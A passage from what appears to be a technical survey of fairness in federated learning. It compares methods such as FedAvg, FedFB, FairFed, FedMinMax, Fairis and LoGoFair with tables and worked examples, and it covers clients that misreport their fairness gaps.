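|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.05 | 77.9% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.217 | 0.198 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 67% |

Shrinking the weights removed about three quarters of the equalized odds gap and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Scaling the other weights in the first layer hardly affected the gap.

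This remedy is limited. Cutting the weights to a tenth of their size nearly hides people's sex from the trained model, which works here because the other features contributed little to the gap. Many institutions already leave out the sensitive attribute, but their models may rely on stand-ins such as postcodes, and the relevant information could then be spread over many parameters. Chang and Shokri do not say which parameters would carry the bias in that case.

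Corbucci and colleagues removed sex, marital status and race from the inputs. They used data from 20 states, with up to 20,000 records each. At some clients, the demographic parity gap was still wider under the federated model than under the client's own local model. However, all of their federated models included a method for reducing gaps, often for an attribute other than the one that mattered most at the client. The study shows that federated models can have wider gaps even without direct access to the sensitive attribute, but it doesn't test plain FedAvg or the proposed mechanism.

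### Tests on medical images and other census data

Chang and Shokri also trained models to diagnose skin lesions from photographs taken at four medical centres, with 1,500 training images from each. Here they measured the difference in accuracy between the sexes.

| Centre | Accuracy, standalone | Accuracy, federated | Gap, standalone | Gap, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 0.024 | 0.056 |
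| 2 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 77.0% | 70.2% | 0.060 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 71.7% | 53.6% | 0.019 | 0.066 |

Joining this federation would have been a bad choice for every centre, because accuracy fell and the gap more than doubled. A centralized model was slightly more accurate than the standalone models at all four centres, so the data themselves were not the obstacle. Federated training was unstable, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 10 to 12 points across four runs. This instability, rather than bias spreading from biased centres, may explain the wider gaps.

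*FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) is the closest replication of the census experiment. It again used income data from the 50 states and Puerto Rico, and compared FedAvg with two kinds of local model, logistic regression and the decision-tree method XGBoost. FedAvg produced a wider demographic parity gap than either local model at most clients, for both sex and race. The comparison is harsher than it would be with unaltered data, because the researchers removed records at 31 of the 51 clients to give every client a sizeable starting gap.

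With five racial groups instead of two, the gaps by race improved slightly overall. But the group with the largest gap at a client was more often a small one, such as American Indians and Alaska Natives. Small groups contribute few records to the average error that FedAvg minimises, so a federated model can fit them poorly without raising that average much.

Heilmann and colleagues found mixed results on Dutch census data. In one version, with marital status as the sensitive attribute, the clients' gaps became more alike after federated training, as expected when every client receives the same model. They conclude that joining a federation can reduce, preserve or worsen bias, depending on the client's data.

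### Other aggregation rules

Methods other than FedAvg also have this problem. Chang and Shokri repeated the income experiment with five alternatives, most of them designed to handle differences between clients better.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap, sex | Equalized odds gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 73.8% | 0.167 | 0.146 |
| FedAvg | 78.5% | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| FedNova | 78.5% | 0.220 | 0.203 |
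| FedOpt | 78.0% | 0.218 | 0.201 |
| FedProx | 78.3% | 0.219 | 0.199 |
| Mime | 78.6% | 0.218 | 0.200 |
| Scaffold | 69.5% | 0.077 | 0.099 |

FedNova, FedOpt, FedProx and Mime gave almost the same results as FedAvg, as expected, since they change how training reaches a low average error but don't take groups into account. Scaffold had much smaller gaps but was less accurate than the standalone models. Its small gaps are no reason to prefer it, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction also has small gaps.

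FedProx did better in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026), which compared users of low-, mid- and high-tier smartphones. FedProx improved fairness between the tiers by 21% relative to FedAvg, but it didn't narrow the gap between the low and middle tiers. Keeping FedAvg and selecting a balanced mix of phones for training improved fairness by 34%. A method that handles differences between clients can also help with differences between these groups because each phone belongs to only one tier, whereas each state has both men and women.

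### Pretrained models

Federations increasingly start from a large pretrained model and have each client train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. The server then averages the adapters. Little direct evidence shows how this affects gaps between demographic groups.

*When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) measured gaps between clients instead, using a pretrained language model. In one experiment where clients' data differed greatly, average accuracy under FedAvg was 78.3%, but accuracy at the worst client was 20.5%. Changing the clients' weights in the model average lowered the worst client's accuracy further, to 19.6% or 17.4%. The gap disappeared when clients' data were more similar. Compared with a smaller network trained from scratch, the pretrained model had a larger gap on one dataset and a smaller one on another, so the direction again depended on the data.

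Oh and Bui (2026) argue in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that averaging adapters could also amplify demographic bias. Clients with different biases may send conflicting updates, and the combined model could have a wider gap between groups than the pretrained model or any single client's version. They present this as a possible failure and do not measure how often it happens. They also warn that the server might not detect it, because clients can report summary counts for yes-or-no decisions, but bias in generated text is harder to count.

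## Reducing group gaps during federated training

Joining a federation can widen the gap between groups, so researchers have proposed many ways to limit it during training. The main difficulty is that no single participant can see all the records that determine the gap across the whole population.

### Debiasing at each client

In the simplest approach, each client trains with a fairness method designed for a single dataset, and the server averages the resulting parameters as in standard FedAvg. In an even more private version, each client trains its own fair model to completion and shares it once. These models form an ensemble that averages their predictions.

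Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, compare an ensemble and repeated averaging with centralized fair training on pooled data. In their theoretical model, all clients have the same number of people, a single feature predicts the outcome in the same way everywhere, and each client knows its own population exactly. They prove that if every client has the same mix of groups but the feature is distributed very differently across clients, the smallest demographic parity gap an ensemble can reach is larger than the smallest gap repeated averaging can reach. When the mix of groups also differs, repeated averaging can't close the gap for some populations where centralized training can.

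One example has two clients, each with equal numbers from two groups. A positive outcome is more likely than not when the feature is above zero. At the first client, the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 70 in both groups. At the second, its mean is 3 in one group and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

The first client's most accurate model selects everyone above zero, which is perfectly fair there because the client's groups don't differ. But at the second client, the same model selects 99.9% of one group and 16% of the other, a gap of 84 points. Because the model is one of two in the ensemble and half of the population is at the second client, it adds a quarter of this gap, or 21 points, to the overall gap. The second client's model can offset little of this. Zeng and colleagues calculate that the ensemble's gap stays above about 21 points however strictly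 the clients enforce fairness.

Repeated averaging avoids this problem because the clients train one shared model, which has to be fair at both clients. In the theory, repeated averaging produces the most accurate single model that keeps the gap at every client within that client's limit. These limits control the overall gap when all clients have the same mix of groups, but not otherwise. Centralized training can limit the overall gap directly.

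Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, show how much difference between clients local debiasing can tolerate. If no client has a gap larger than α, then:

global gap ≤ α + β

For demographic parity, β measures how far the ratio of the two groups at any client differs from the ratio in the whole population. If the groups are equal in size overall and split 52 to 48 at one client, the ratio there is 1.083, so β is about 0.08 and local parity keeps the global gap below 8 or 9 percentage points. With a 90 to 10 split, the ratio is 9 and β is 8, which makes the bound useless because no gap can exceed 1. A similar bound holds for equal opportunity but not for predictive parity, because the number of people flagged in each group depends on the model.

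Researchers still develop local methods because these methods are easy to add to an existing federation. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) combines a fairness penalty with oversampling at each client without changing the server's averaging rule. The method can therefore run with FedAvg or another rule, but the penalty still acts on one client's data at a time.

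### Weighting groups in the training loss

Zeng and colleagues designed FedFB to imitate centralized fair training. It adapts FairBatch, a method for single datasets that changes how much each kind of mistake counts in each group. With two groups of equal size, every client trains to reduce this loss:

loss = Σ [λₐ × FPₐ + (1 − λₐ) × FNₐ]

The sum runs over the groups. FPₐ and FNₐ are the shares of group *a* who are false positives and false negatives, although training uses a smooth approximation of these shares. Raising λₐ increases the penalty for false positives in group *a* and reduces the penalty for false negatives, so the model selects fewer people from that group.

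The server adjusts the weights every few rounds:

λₐ ← λₐ + α × μₐ/‖μ‖

Here μₐ is group *a*'s selection rate minus the other group's, α sets the step size, and ‖μ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values. With two groups, one weight rises and the other falls by the same fixed amount at each update, until the selection rates match.

In the earlier example of groups H and L, where the model knows everyone's true probability, this process leads to the most accurate rule under demographic parity. For someone whose true probability is η, the expected loss is λₐ(1 − η) if they are flagged and (1 − λₐ)η if they are not, so the best cut-off for each group equals its weight λₐ. Both weights start at 0.5. FedFB then raises group H's weight and lowers group L's until the selection rates match, which happens at the cut-offs derived earlier, 0.625 and 0.375. A model without access to group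 membership could only approximate these cut-offs.

Each client sends the server its model parameters and its contribution to the gap between the groups. Ezzeldin and colleagues object that this reveals how the model performs on each client's groups. Secure aggregation largely addresses this objection because the server then receives only totals. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version in which each client sends a figure rounded to 10 bits, and it still performed well.

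### How much accuracy FedFB lost

Zeng and colleagues tested small neural networks on one synthetic and three real datasets. They split Adult and COMPAS between two clients each, and Bank, which comes from a bank's marketing campaign, among three. They measured the gap as the largest difference between any group's selection rate and the overall rate, so it is smaller than the difference between two groups' rates. Each table cell shows accuracy, then the gap, averaged over five runs.

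| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Bank | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.9% / 0.153 | 65.5% / 0.167 | 89.8% / 0.026 | 88.6% / 0.406 |
| Ensemble of locally fair models | 82.5% / 0.034 | 62.0% / 0.088 | 89.2% / 0.014 | 72.7% / 0.248 |
| Local debiasing with FedAvg | 80.1% / 0.123 | 59.5% / 0.059 | 89.3% / 0.017 | 82.3% / 0.305 |
| FedFB | 80.4% / 0.028 | 60.6% / 0.086 | 88.3% / 0.000 | 72.5% / 0.051 |
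| Centralized fair training | 81.4% / 0.010 | 61.6% / 0.036 | 88.3% / 0.000 | 72.6% / 0.028 |

FedFB narrowed the gap between groups on every dataset but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on Adult, 4.9 on COMPAS, 1.5 on Bank and 16.1 on the synthetic data.

Most of this loss comes from the fairness constraint. Centralized fair training, which pools the data, was less accurate than FedAvg by 1.5 points on Adult, 3.9 on COMPAS, 1.5 on Bank and 16.0 on the synthetic data. Decentralization therefore accounts for about 1 point on Adult and COMPAS and almost nothing on the other two. Decentralization also leaves somewhat larger gaps between groups, although on COMPAS the differences between FedFB and centralized training are within the variation between runs. The comparison is approximate because FedAvg stands in for a centralized model without a fairness constraint, which the table doesn't include.

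About 88.3% of the people in the Bank dataset turned down the bank's offer, so a model that predicts "no" for everybody is 88.3% accurate and has no gap. FedFB and centralized training both had exactly this accuracy and gap in every run. They probably both learned to predict "no" for everybody, which makes their results on Bank less impressive.

The ranking of the methods doesn't fully match the theory either. On Adult, the ensemble was more accurate than repeated averaging and had a much smaller gap. It was also 2.1 points more accurate than FedFB, with a gap only 0.006 larger. The proofs compare the smallest gap each method can reach under particular conditions, so these results don't contradict them. Still, a federation shouldn't rule out an ensemble without testing it.

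Zeng and colleagues also varied how much the clients differed in the synthetic data. FedFB's accuracy was 66.9% with low heterogeneity, 72.5% with medium and 70.3% with high. Its gap was smallest, at 0.013, when the clients differed most. The accuracy of centralized training stayed at 72.6% because pooling the data removes the division between clients.

### Weighting clients in the average

FairFed, the method of Ezzeldin and colleagues, leaves debiasing to the clients and changes how much each of them counts in the server's average. In each round, client *k* calculates its mismatch, the distance between the global gap and its own:

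Δₖ = |global gap − local gap at *k*|

Its weight then changes as follows:

new weight = old weight − β × (Δₖ − average Δ)

Clients gain weight when their local gaps are close to the global gap and lose it otherwise. β controls how fast the weights change, and β = 0 gives ordinary FedAvg. If a client has nobody in one group whose true label is positive, it can't calculate an equal opportunity gap, so it uses the difference between its accuracy and the average accuracy instead.

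Suppose the global gap is 10 points, and three hospitals with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% have gaps of 12, 5 and 30 points. Their mismatches are 2, 5 and 20 points, which average 9. With β = 1, the new weights are 47%, 39% and 14%. If the gaps stayed the same, the weights would be 54%, 43% and 3% after the next round, and the third hospital's weight would fall below zero in the round after that.

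The hospital with the 5-point gap is the fairest of the three, but it gains less weight than the one with the 12-point gap. FairFed gives more weight to clients whose gaps are closer to that of the whole population, on the theory that debiasing that works at a typical client will also work overall. It therefore depends on the clients' local methods to reduce the gap.

FairFed reveals less to the server about individual clients than many other methods do. The server obtains the global gap, the average accuracy, the average mismatch and the weighted sum of the updates through secure aggregation. The clients compute their own weights, so the server never receives an individual client's gap.

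Ezzeldin and colleagues tested FairFed with logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on COMPAS, with race. They split each group's members among clients in random proportions controlled by a parameter α. A smaller α makes the mix of groups differ more between clients. The table shows the size of the equal opportunity gap, averaged over 20 runs, with Adult first and COMPAS second.

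| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.174 / 0.065 | 0.173 / 0.071 | 0.176 / 0.067 | 0.179 / 0.076 | 0.180 / 0.078 |
| Best local debiasing | 0.052 / 0.055 | 0.009 / 0.051 | 0.006 / 0.054 | 0.013 / 0.038 | 0.014 / 0.035 |
| FedFB | 0.019 / 0.062 | 0.015 / 0.061 | 0.015 / 0.063 | 0.012 / 0.077 | 0.012 / 0.072 |
| FairFed with reweighting | 0.017 / 0.057 | 0.001 / 0.065 | 0.018 / 0.053 | 0.016 / 0.067 | 0.013 / 0.061 |
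| FairFed with FairBatch | 0.020 / 0.048 | 0.001 / 0.048 | 0.000 / 0.049 | 0.005 / 0.035 | 0.004 / 0.031 |
| FairFed with fair features | 0.023 / 0.037 | 0.009 / 0.023 | 0.071 / 0.043 | 0.174 / 0.046 | 0.187 / 0.039 |

On Adult, FairFed helped most when the clients differed most. At α = 0.1, it reduced the gap to about 2 points, compared with 5 for the best local debiasing, and FedFB did equally well. When the clients were more alike, local debiasing alone was nearly as good as FairFed. The version with fair features, which transforms the data before training, stopped working on Adult when the clients were similar. When clients are nearly identical, their mismatches are too, so FairFed has little to adjust and the result depends on the local method.

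On COMPAS, the initial gap was smaller but harder to close. The best version at α = 0.1 reduced it from 6.5 to 3.7 points and lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 66.1%. On Adult, FairFed's accuracy was between 82.4% and 83.4%, compared with about 83.6% for FedAvg. FedFB lost more accuracy in its original test on Adult, but that test used a different model and metric. FairFed still left an 11- to 19-point gap in selection rates on Adult, which is expected when base rates differ and the method is designed for equal opportunity.

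Ezzeldin and colleagues used the 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients and compared income predictions for white people with those for everyone else. FairFed modestly narrowed the equal opportunity gap, from 0.062 to 0.050, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 80%. Local reweighting slightly widened the gap, to 0.066.

They also predicted stress from wearable sensors worn by nurses and nursing assistants at a Los Angeles hospital, with three occupational groups as clients. The gap between women and men fell from 0.199 to 0.004, and accuracy fell from 56.7% to 55.6%. However, predicting "not stressed" for everyone would be right about 53% of the time, so the models had learned very little, and the small gap is weak evidence for the method.

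Later comparisons disagree on which method is best. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) scored methods by hypervolume, which is larger when a method offers better combinations of low error and a small demographic parity gap. FedFB scored higher than FairFed on all four datasets, but the difference ranged from negligible (0.883 versus 0.878) to very large (0.763 versus 0.270).

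*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) compared FairFed with FedAvg and its own weighting rule, using five clients. FedAvg had the smallest equal opportunity gap on two credit datasets, and FairFed had the smallest on Adult, at 0.150 against 0.209 for FedAvg. The clients did not use the local debiasing that FairFed relies on, and the results varied widely over only three runs. Even so, changing the clients' weights did not reliably reduce gaps by itself in these tests.

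### Penalising the global gap at every client

A federation can also include the global gap directly in each client's training. Wang and colleagues do this with a method called FedGFT, in which client *k* minimises:

prediction loss at *k* + λ × *C* × *F*ₖ

*F*ₖ is the client's contribution to the global gap, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The server sends every client the same number *C*, which depends on the size and direction of the global gap in the previous round. If the model selects too few women overall, each client reduces its penalty by selecting more women or fewer men.

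This works even when a client has members of only one group, because the client doesn't need to compute a gap from its own data. A hospital with only female patients can still help close a gap between women and men elsewhere. But the same penalty applies at a client where the model already favours women, so closing the global gap can widen the local one.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning*, also try to protect individual clients. Their server keeps raising the penalty while the gap exceeds a set limit. It then compares the directions of the clients' updates and adjusts those that conflict, so that no client's accuracy suffers too much. This requires each client to report the fairness metric for each group and the direction in which training would change it. The server therefore learns much more about each client's groups than it does under FairFed.

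*FedFACT* lets the federation set a limit on the global gap and a different limit for each client. The method converts these limits into penalties for particular mistakes. A wrong rejection might carry a larger penalty for women than for men throughout the federation, and a still larger one at a hospital with a large local gap. Because the penalties differ by client, the trained models also differ. The method also handles predictions with more than two possible outcomes, whereas most earlier ones assume a yes-or-no decision. It balanced accuracy, global fairness and local fairness better than the existing methods it was compared with.

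### Training for the worst-served group

*Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) presents FedMinMax, a method that minimises the average loss of the group with the highest loss rather than equalising losses across groups. This avoids raising other groups' losses when doing so wouldn't help the worst-off group.

One round of FedMinMax goes as follows.

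1. The server sends out the model and a weight for each group.
2. Each client takes a single training step using all its records, counting each group's mistakes according to its weight.
3. Each client returns its new parameters and its average loss for each group.
4. The server averages the parameters and increases the weights of the groups with the highest losses.

FedMinMax averages a single step from each client, which gives the same result as taking one step on the pooled data. It therefore produces exactly the same model as centralized worst-group training with the same starting point and settings. FedAvg lacks this guarantee because its clients take many steps before averaging. However, FedMinMax needs every client to take part in every round and takes only one step per round.

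Worst-group training can greatly increase the better-served group's error. In Papadaki and colleagues' synthetic data, the outcome has a probability of 30% or 60% in one group, depending on a feature, and 10% or 90% in the other. The model sees the feature but not the group. A model that minimises the average squared error predicts 20% or 75%, which gives errors of 0.241 in the first group and 0.106 in the second. A model trained to minimise the worst group's error predicts 30% or 60%, which are the first group's true probabilities. That group's error falls by 0.016 to 0.225, while the second group's rises by 0.049 to 0.155. The total error is higher, and a gap remains because the model cannot lower the first group's error any further.

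How one defines the groups also matters. On Adult, Papadaki and colleagues combined sex with income, so one group was high-earning women and another was low-earning women. The highest loss then reflects the worst error rate for either sex, which brings the objective closer to equalized odds. On the image datasets, the groups were types of clothing or object, so those results have little to do with demographic fairness. In all of these tests, FedMinMax served the worst-off group at least as well as the other federated methods.

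### Noisy estimates from small groups

All these methods rely on estimated rates, which can be very imprecise at a small client. Suppose a model finds 80% of truly positive patients in some group, and one hospital has 20 such patients. The standard error there is about 9 percentage points, so the hospital could easily measure a rate of 70% or 90%.

Under FairFed, noise in the measured group gaps probably reduces small clients' influence on the model. FairFed penalizes a client whose gap differs from the global gap in either direction, even if the difference is due to chance. A small hospital measures its gap on the same patients every round, so the penalty can build up. If the only patients from a minority group are at that hospital, the model may then learn less about that group.

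Pooling counts before calculating a rate reduces the problem. Ten hospitals with 20 such patients each have 200 in total, which lowers the standard error to about 3 points. FedFB and FedMinMax both combine information this way. Papadaki and colleagues compared FedMinMax with a version that gives each group a separate weight at each client. With 40 clients that all had the same mix of clothing images, the worst group's loss was 0.346 with separate weights and 0.307 with shared ones. With 10 clients, and therefore more images per group at each, the losses were almost equal, at 0.316 with separate weights and 0.310 with shared ones.

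Pooling doesn't help a client that has to debias its own model. *AFed* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four simulated clients, each drawing 85% of its data from one cluster. It trains a generator, a model that produces artificial features typical of a given group, and shares it with all clients. Each client then pairs its real records with artificial counterparts from the other group and penalises the model for treating the two differently. In the simulation, the artificial data resembled the clients' combined data.

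The generator can only pass on what some client's data contain, so it can't do much for a group that is rare at every client. Artificial features based on a handful of people might also reveal information about them, and Chen and colleagues leave privacy protection for later work.

Smoothing is another option for attributes measured on a scale, such as age. In *OursFed*, Xin, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate at each age partly from people of similar ages, so a few unusual records have less effect. In their simulations, disturbing some of the data changed the smoothed estimate less than the ordinary one. The method makes less sense for race because racial groups have no natural order, so there are no adjacent groups to include in the estimate.

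### Clients that misreport their gaps

A client may also report a false gap on purpose, perhaps to get a larger payment, more influence over the shared model or a better reputation with regulators. Secure aggregation makes this harder to detect because the server receives only totals and can't identify which client lied.

Xin and colleagues analyse a federation that pays clients partly according to how fair they are. If the server accepts clients' own fairness reports without checking them, every client does best by claiming the highest level. They therefore propose a menu of contracts, each specifying a fairness level, an amount of data and a reward.

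Suppose a batch of data costs any client 1 to provide. One contract offers a reward of 2 for 1 batch, and another offers 6 for 4 batches. A client receives the reward multiplied by its fairness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A client with a fairness of 0.8 earns 0.6 from the small contract (0.8 × 2 − 1) and 0.8 from the large one (0.8 × 6 − 4), so it chooses the large one. A client with a fairness of 0.5 would break even with the small contract and lose 1 with the large one, so it gains nothing by pretending to be fairer.

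The formula multiplies the reward by the client's actual fairness, but the server can't observe that without checking the client's data. If the payment depended on the reported figure instead, a client could exaggerate again. The scheme also assumes that clients take part for payment, which may not be true of a network of hospitals.

OursFed then weights each client by its amount of data times its fairness. Compared with weighting by data alone, this reduced bias on COMPAS from 0.29 to 0.12 and accuracy from 84% to 80%. On Adult, it reduced bias from 0.16 to 0.12, and accuracy stayed at 85%. Xin and colleagues did not compare OursFed with FairFed or FedFB, and they measured bias differently, so these figures don't show which method is better.

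Some clients may want to make the shared model unfair. Trivedi and colleagues describe attacks in which a client trains a model that is about as accurate as the others but treats groups very differently, so defences based on accuracy don't detect it. They cite a study in which a single malicious client raised the demographic parity gap under FairFed by 17% when the data were divided at random and by 46% when divided by attribute.

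A client can also exploit FairFed by training its local gap to match the global one. It then has no mismatch, so it gains weight while remaining biased. When Trivedi and colleagues tried this on a German credit dataset with three clients, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%. The honest clients had almost no gap, so the attacker had to remove most of its own bias to match them. The attack would be more useful in a federation whose honest clients are already unfair, although the attacker never matched the global gap when Trivedi and colleagues tested two such datasets.

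Fairis closes the loophole by basing the weight on the size of the client's own gap:

weight ∝ η − local gap

With η = 1.01, the three hospitals in the FairFed example would have weights of 34.8%, 37.5% and 27.7%. The fairest hospital now has the largest weight, and no hospital's weight can fall to zero as long as η is above 1. The server also limits the size of each update, because an attacker could otherwise make up for a small weight by sending a very large update.

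On a Taiwanese credit dataset, Fairis cut an attacker's weight from an equal share of 33% to 20% when the attacker's accuracy was within about 1 point of normal. On Adult, it gave milder attackers slightly more than an equal share because the honest clients had such large gaps that the attackers looked fair by comparison. Fairis relies on local gaps, so it can also miss unfairness across the whole population. Trivedi and colleagues construct a case in which every client has a gap of zero but the pooled gap is 98 points.

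A server-side defence may keep group gaps small even when most clients are unreliable. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) tested such a defence for training with a single exchange of information. On a dataset of law students with 20% unreliable clients, the defence gave 84.5% accuracy and a demographic parity gap of 0.037. Of two alternatives, FedASL did about as well, and FedNolowe gave 86.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.087. With 60% unreliable clients, the gap was 0.040 under the defence, 0.257 under FedNolowe and 0.495 under FedASL.

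Fairis allows for clients that train maliciously but still assumes that they report their gaps honestly. Confirming who sent a figure doesn't show that it is correct. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that clients could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, or that the server could recheck a sample of the reports. Neither check is part of their method yet. Even a zero-knowledge proof wouldn't show that the client had used data from its real patients or customers, so a federation may still need an outside auditor with access to the records.

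## Adjusting the model or its decisions for each client

Most methods in the previous section produce one model for the whole federation. A federation can also adjust a shared model's decisions separately at each client, or train different models for different clients. Clients with different populations can then meet a fairness requirement in different ways.

### Why one fair model can waste accuracy

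*pFedFair* proves that clients with different majority groups may need different rules under demographic parity, even if people with the same features and group have the same outcome at every client.

Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each. Group H makes up 80% of the patients at hospital 1 and 20% at hospital 2, and the rest are in group L. At both hospitals, 50% of group H and 30% of group L are truly positive, and a model can predict the outcome perfectly.

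Under demographic parity, a hospital makes the fewest mistakes if it selects both groups at the base rate of its majority group. Hospital 1 selects 50% of each group, so it classifies everyone in group H correctly and wrongly flags 40 of its 200 patients in group L. Hospital 2 selects 30% of each group and misses 40 positive patients in group H. Both hospitals are 96% accurate.

If each group's patients have the same features at both hospitals, a shared rule selects the same share of that group at both. Any share between 30% and 50% gives 200 mistakes and an overall accuracy of 90%. At 50%, hospital 1 is still 96% accurate, but hospital 2 drops to 84%.

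In a larger federation, the most accurate shared rule follows the overall majority, so clients with a different majority lose the most accuracy. According to the proof in *pFedFair*, such a client loses (2*m* − 1) × the base-rate gap, where *m* is the share of its patients in its own majority group. For hospital 2, the loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12 percentage points.

The loss is much smaller when prediction is imperfect. Suppose, as in earlier sections, that the model knows only each person's true probability, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group H and from 0 to 0.6 in group L. The best shared cut-offs are 0.625 for H and 0.375 for L. The best separate cut-offs, in the same order, are 0.54 and 0.33 at hospital 1, and 0.74 and 0.44 at hospital 2.

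| | One rule for both hospitals | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, perfect prediction | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy, imperfect prediction | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Global selection gap, perfect prediction | 0 | 12 points |
| Global selection gap, imperfect prediction | 0 | 11.5 points |

The separate rules create a global gap because most of group H goes to the hospital that selects more people. Also requiring global parity would force both hospitals to select the same share of patients, as explained earlier, and the shared rule is the best way to do that here. In this example, the hospitals gain accuracy only by giving up global parity.

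### A linear program for local and global limits

Duan and colleagues adjust a trained model's decisions to meet limits on both the local and global gaps. Their method works as follows for equalized odds and yes-or-no decisions.

1. The clients train a model with FedAvg. It estimates each person's probability of the outcome from their features, group and client, and predicts whichever outcome is more likely.
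2. Each client works out what share of its records falls into each combination of group and true outcome, and what share the model classifies correctly in each. It sends these figures to the server.
3. The server chooses a target *z*ᵢ for each combination *i* of group, client and true outcome. The target is the share of those people whom the final decisions should classify correctly. The server maximises accuracy, Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the combination's share of the population, while keeping the gaps within the limits.
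4. Each client receives its targets and meets them by randomly replacing some of the model's decisions.

Step 3 is a linear program. Each local limit restricts the difference between two targets, and each global limit restricts the difference between two weighted averages of targets. With 50 clients and two groups, there are 200 targets to choose.

The server also has to know which targets are achievable. For each group at each client, it allows any random mixture of following the model, flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Suppose the model has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in some group, and the targets are 80% and 12%. The client follows the model for a random 85% of the group, flags another 3.5% whatever the model predicts, and leaves the remaining 11.5% unflagged. The true positive rate is then 0.85 × 90% + 3.5%, or 80%.

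For demographic parity, the server instead chooses how often to reverse each kind of decision. If the model selects 40% of men and 20% of women, a client could reverse a fifth of the men's selections and select 15% of the women the model rejected. It would then select 32% of each group.

Duan and colleagues tested this version on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. One client had the people with PhDs and the other had everyone else. They added random noise to the figures that clients send in step 2 to make them differentially private. Differential privacy means that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The local gap in the table is the average over the two clients.

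| Method | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.287 | 0.215 | 84.8% |
| Linear program, no noise | 0.019 | 0.015 | 81.3% |
| Linear program, ε = 1 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 81.7% |
| Linear program, ε = 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 81.3% |
| Linear program, ε = 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 82.0% |
| Linear program, ε = 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 81.5% |

The program removed more than 90% of both gaps and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is about 76% accurate on Adult, so the drop is more than a third of FedAvg's advantage over that model.

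More privacy left larger gaps because the noise gives the server slightly wrong targets, but it did not reduce accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the noise is equivalent to miscounting by about 10 people on average, whatever the client's size. That hardly matters for a group of 5,000 but could badly distort the rates of a group of 50. The noise protects only these figures, not the parameters that clients exchange during training.

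Reversing decisions at random also loses a lot of accuracy when used to close a gap. In the two-group example with equal group sizes, moving the cut-offs achieves demographic parity and lowers accuracy by 2.1 points. Random reversals lower it by 8.3 points because they are as likely to affect someone with a probability of 0.99 as someone with a probability of 0.51. Duan and colleagues derive a more exact program that uses the full scores, but it becomes impractical to compute as the number of possible outcomes grows.

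In a separate comparison on Adult, the linear program was 81.0% accurate, with a local gap of 0.039 and a global gap of 0.003. With only a global limit, it was still 81.0% accurate, but the local gap was 0.155. FairFed was 78.4% accurate, with a local gap of 0.031 and a global gap of 0.030.

Limiting only the global gap can make local gaps worse. Duan and colleagues treated the 50 states as clients, predicted who had public health insurance, and compared true positive rates for white and non-white people. The average local gap was 0.103 under FedAvg and 0.163 with only a global limit. With both global and local limits, it was 0.041, and accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.4%.

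The accuracy loss was larger for skin lesions, where the model chose among four diagnoses and the clients were five age groups. Limiting both gaps lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 69.4%, while limiting only the global gap lowered it to 74.9%. The loss also depended on how much the clients differed. Reducing both gaps from 0.3 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value when every client had the same share of women, and by 8.1% when the share ranged from 10% to 90%.

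### Different cut-offs at each client

*LoGoFair* moves the cut-offs instead of reversing decisions at random. For demographic parity, its best rule adds a local term to the cut-offs derived earlier for a single population:

cut-off for group H = 1/2 + λ/(2πₕ) + μ/(2ρₕ)

cut-off for group L = 1/2 − λ/(2πₗ) − μ/(2ρₗ)

Here πₕ is group H's share of the whole population, and ρₕ is the share of the whole population who belong to group H and are at this client. All clients share the same λ, which controls the global gap, and each has its own μ, which controls its local gap. Either value can be negative if the gap is in the opposite direction.

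The clients first train an ordinary model. Each one then adjusts its own μ on held-out data and sends the server a suggested change to λ. The server combines these changes and returns the new λ. In tests, the results settled within 10 rounds.

If the model's scores are the true probabilities and ties between people are negligible, this rule is the most accurate one that meets all the limits. Real scores are estimates, so a real model can lose more accuracy than necessary and fail to meet the limits on new data.

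*FedFACT* extends this approach to more than two groups and more than two outcomes. Its version for trained models has a similar guarantee, but the version that acts during training, described in the previous section, has a weaker one. If the clients' models come close enough to the best response in each round, the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

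The table shows demographic parity results from *FedFACT*, which set both limits at 0.01. COMPAS had two clients and the other datasets had five. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and ENEM contains Brazilian school exam results. Each cell shows accuracy, the global gap and the largest local gap, averaged over five runs.

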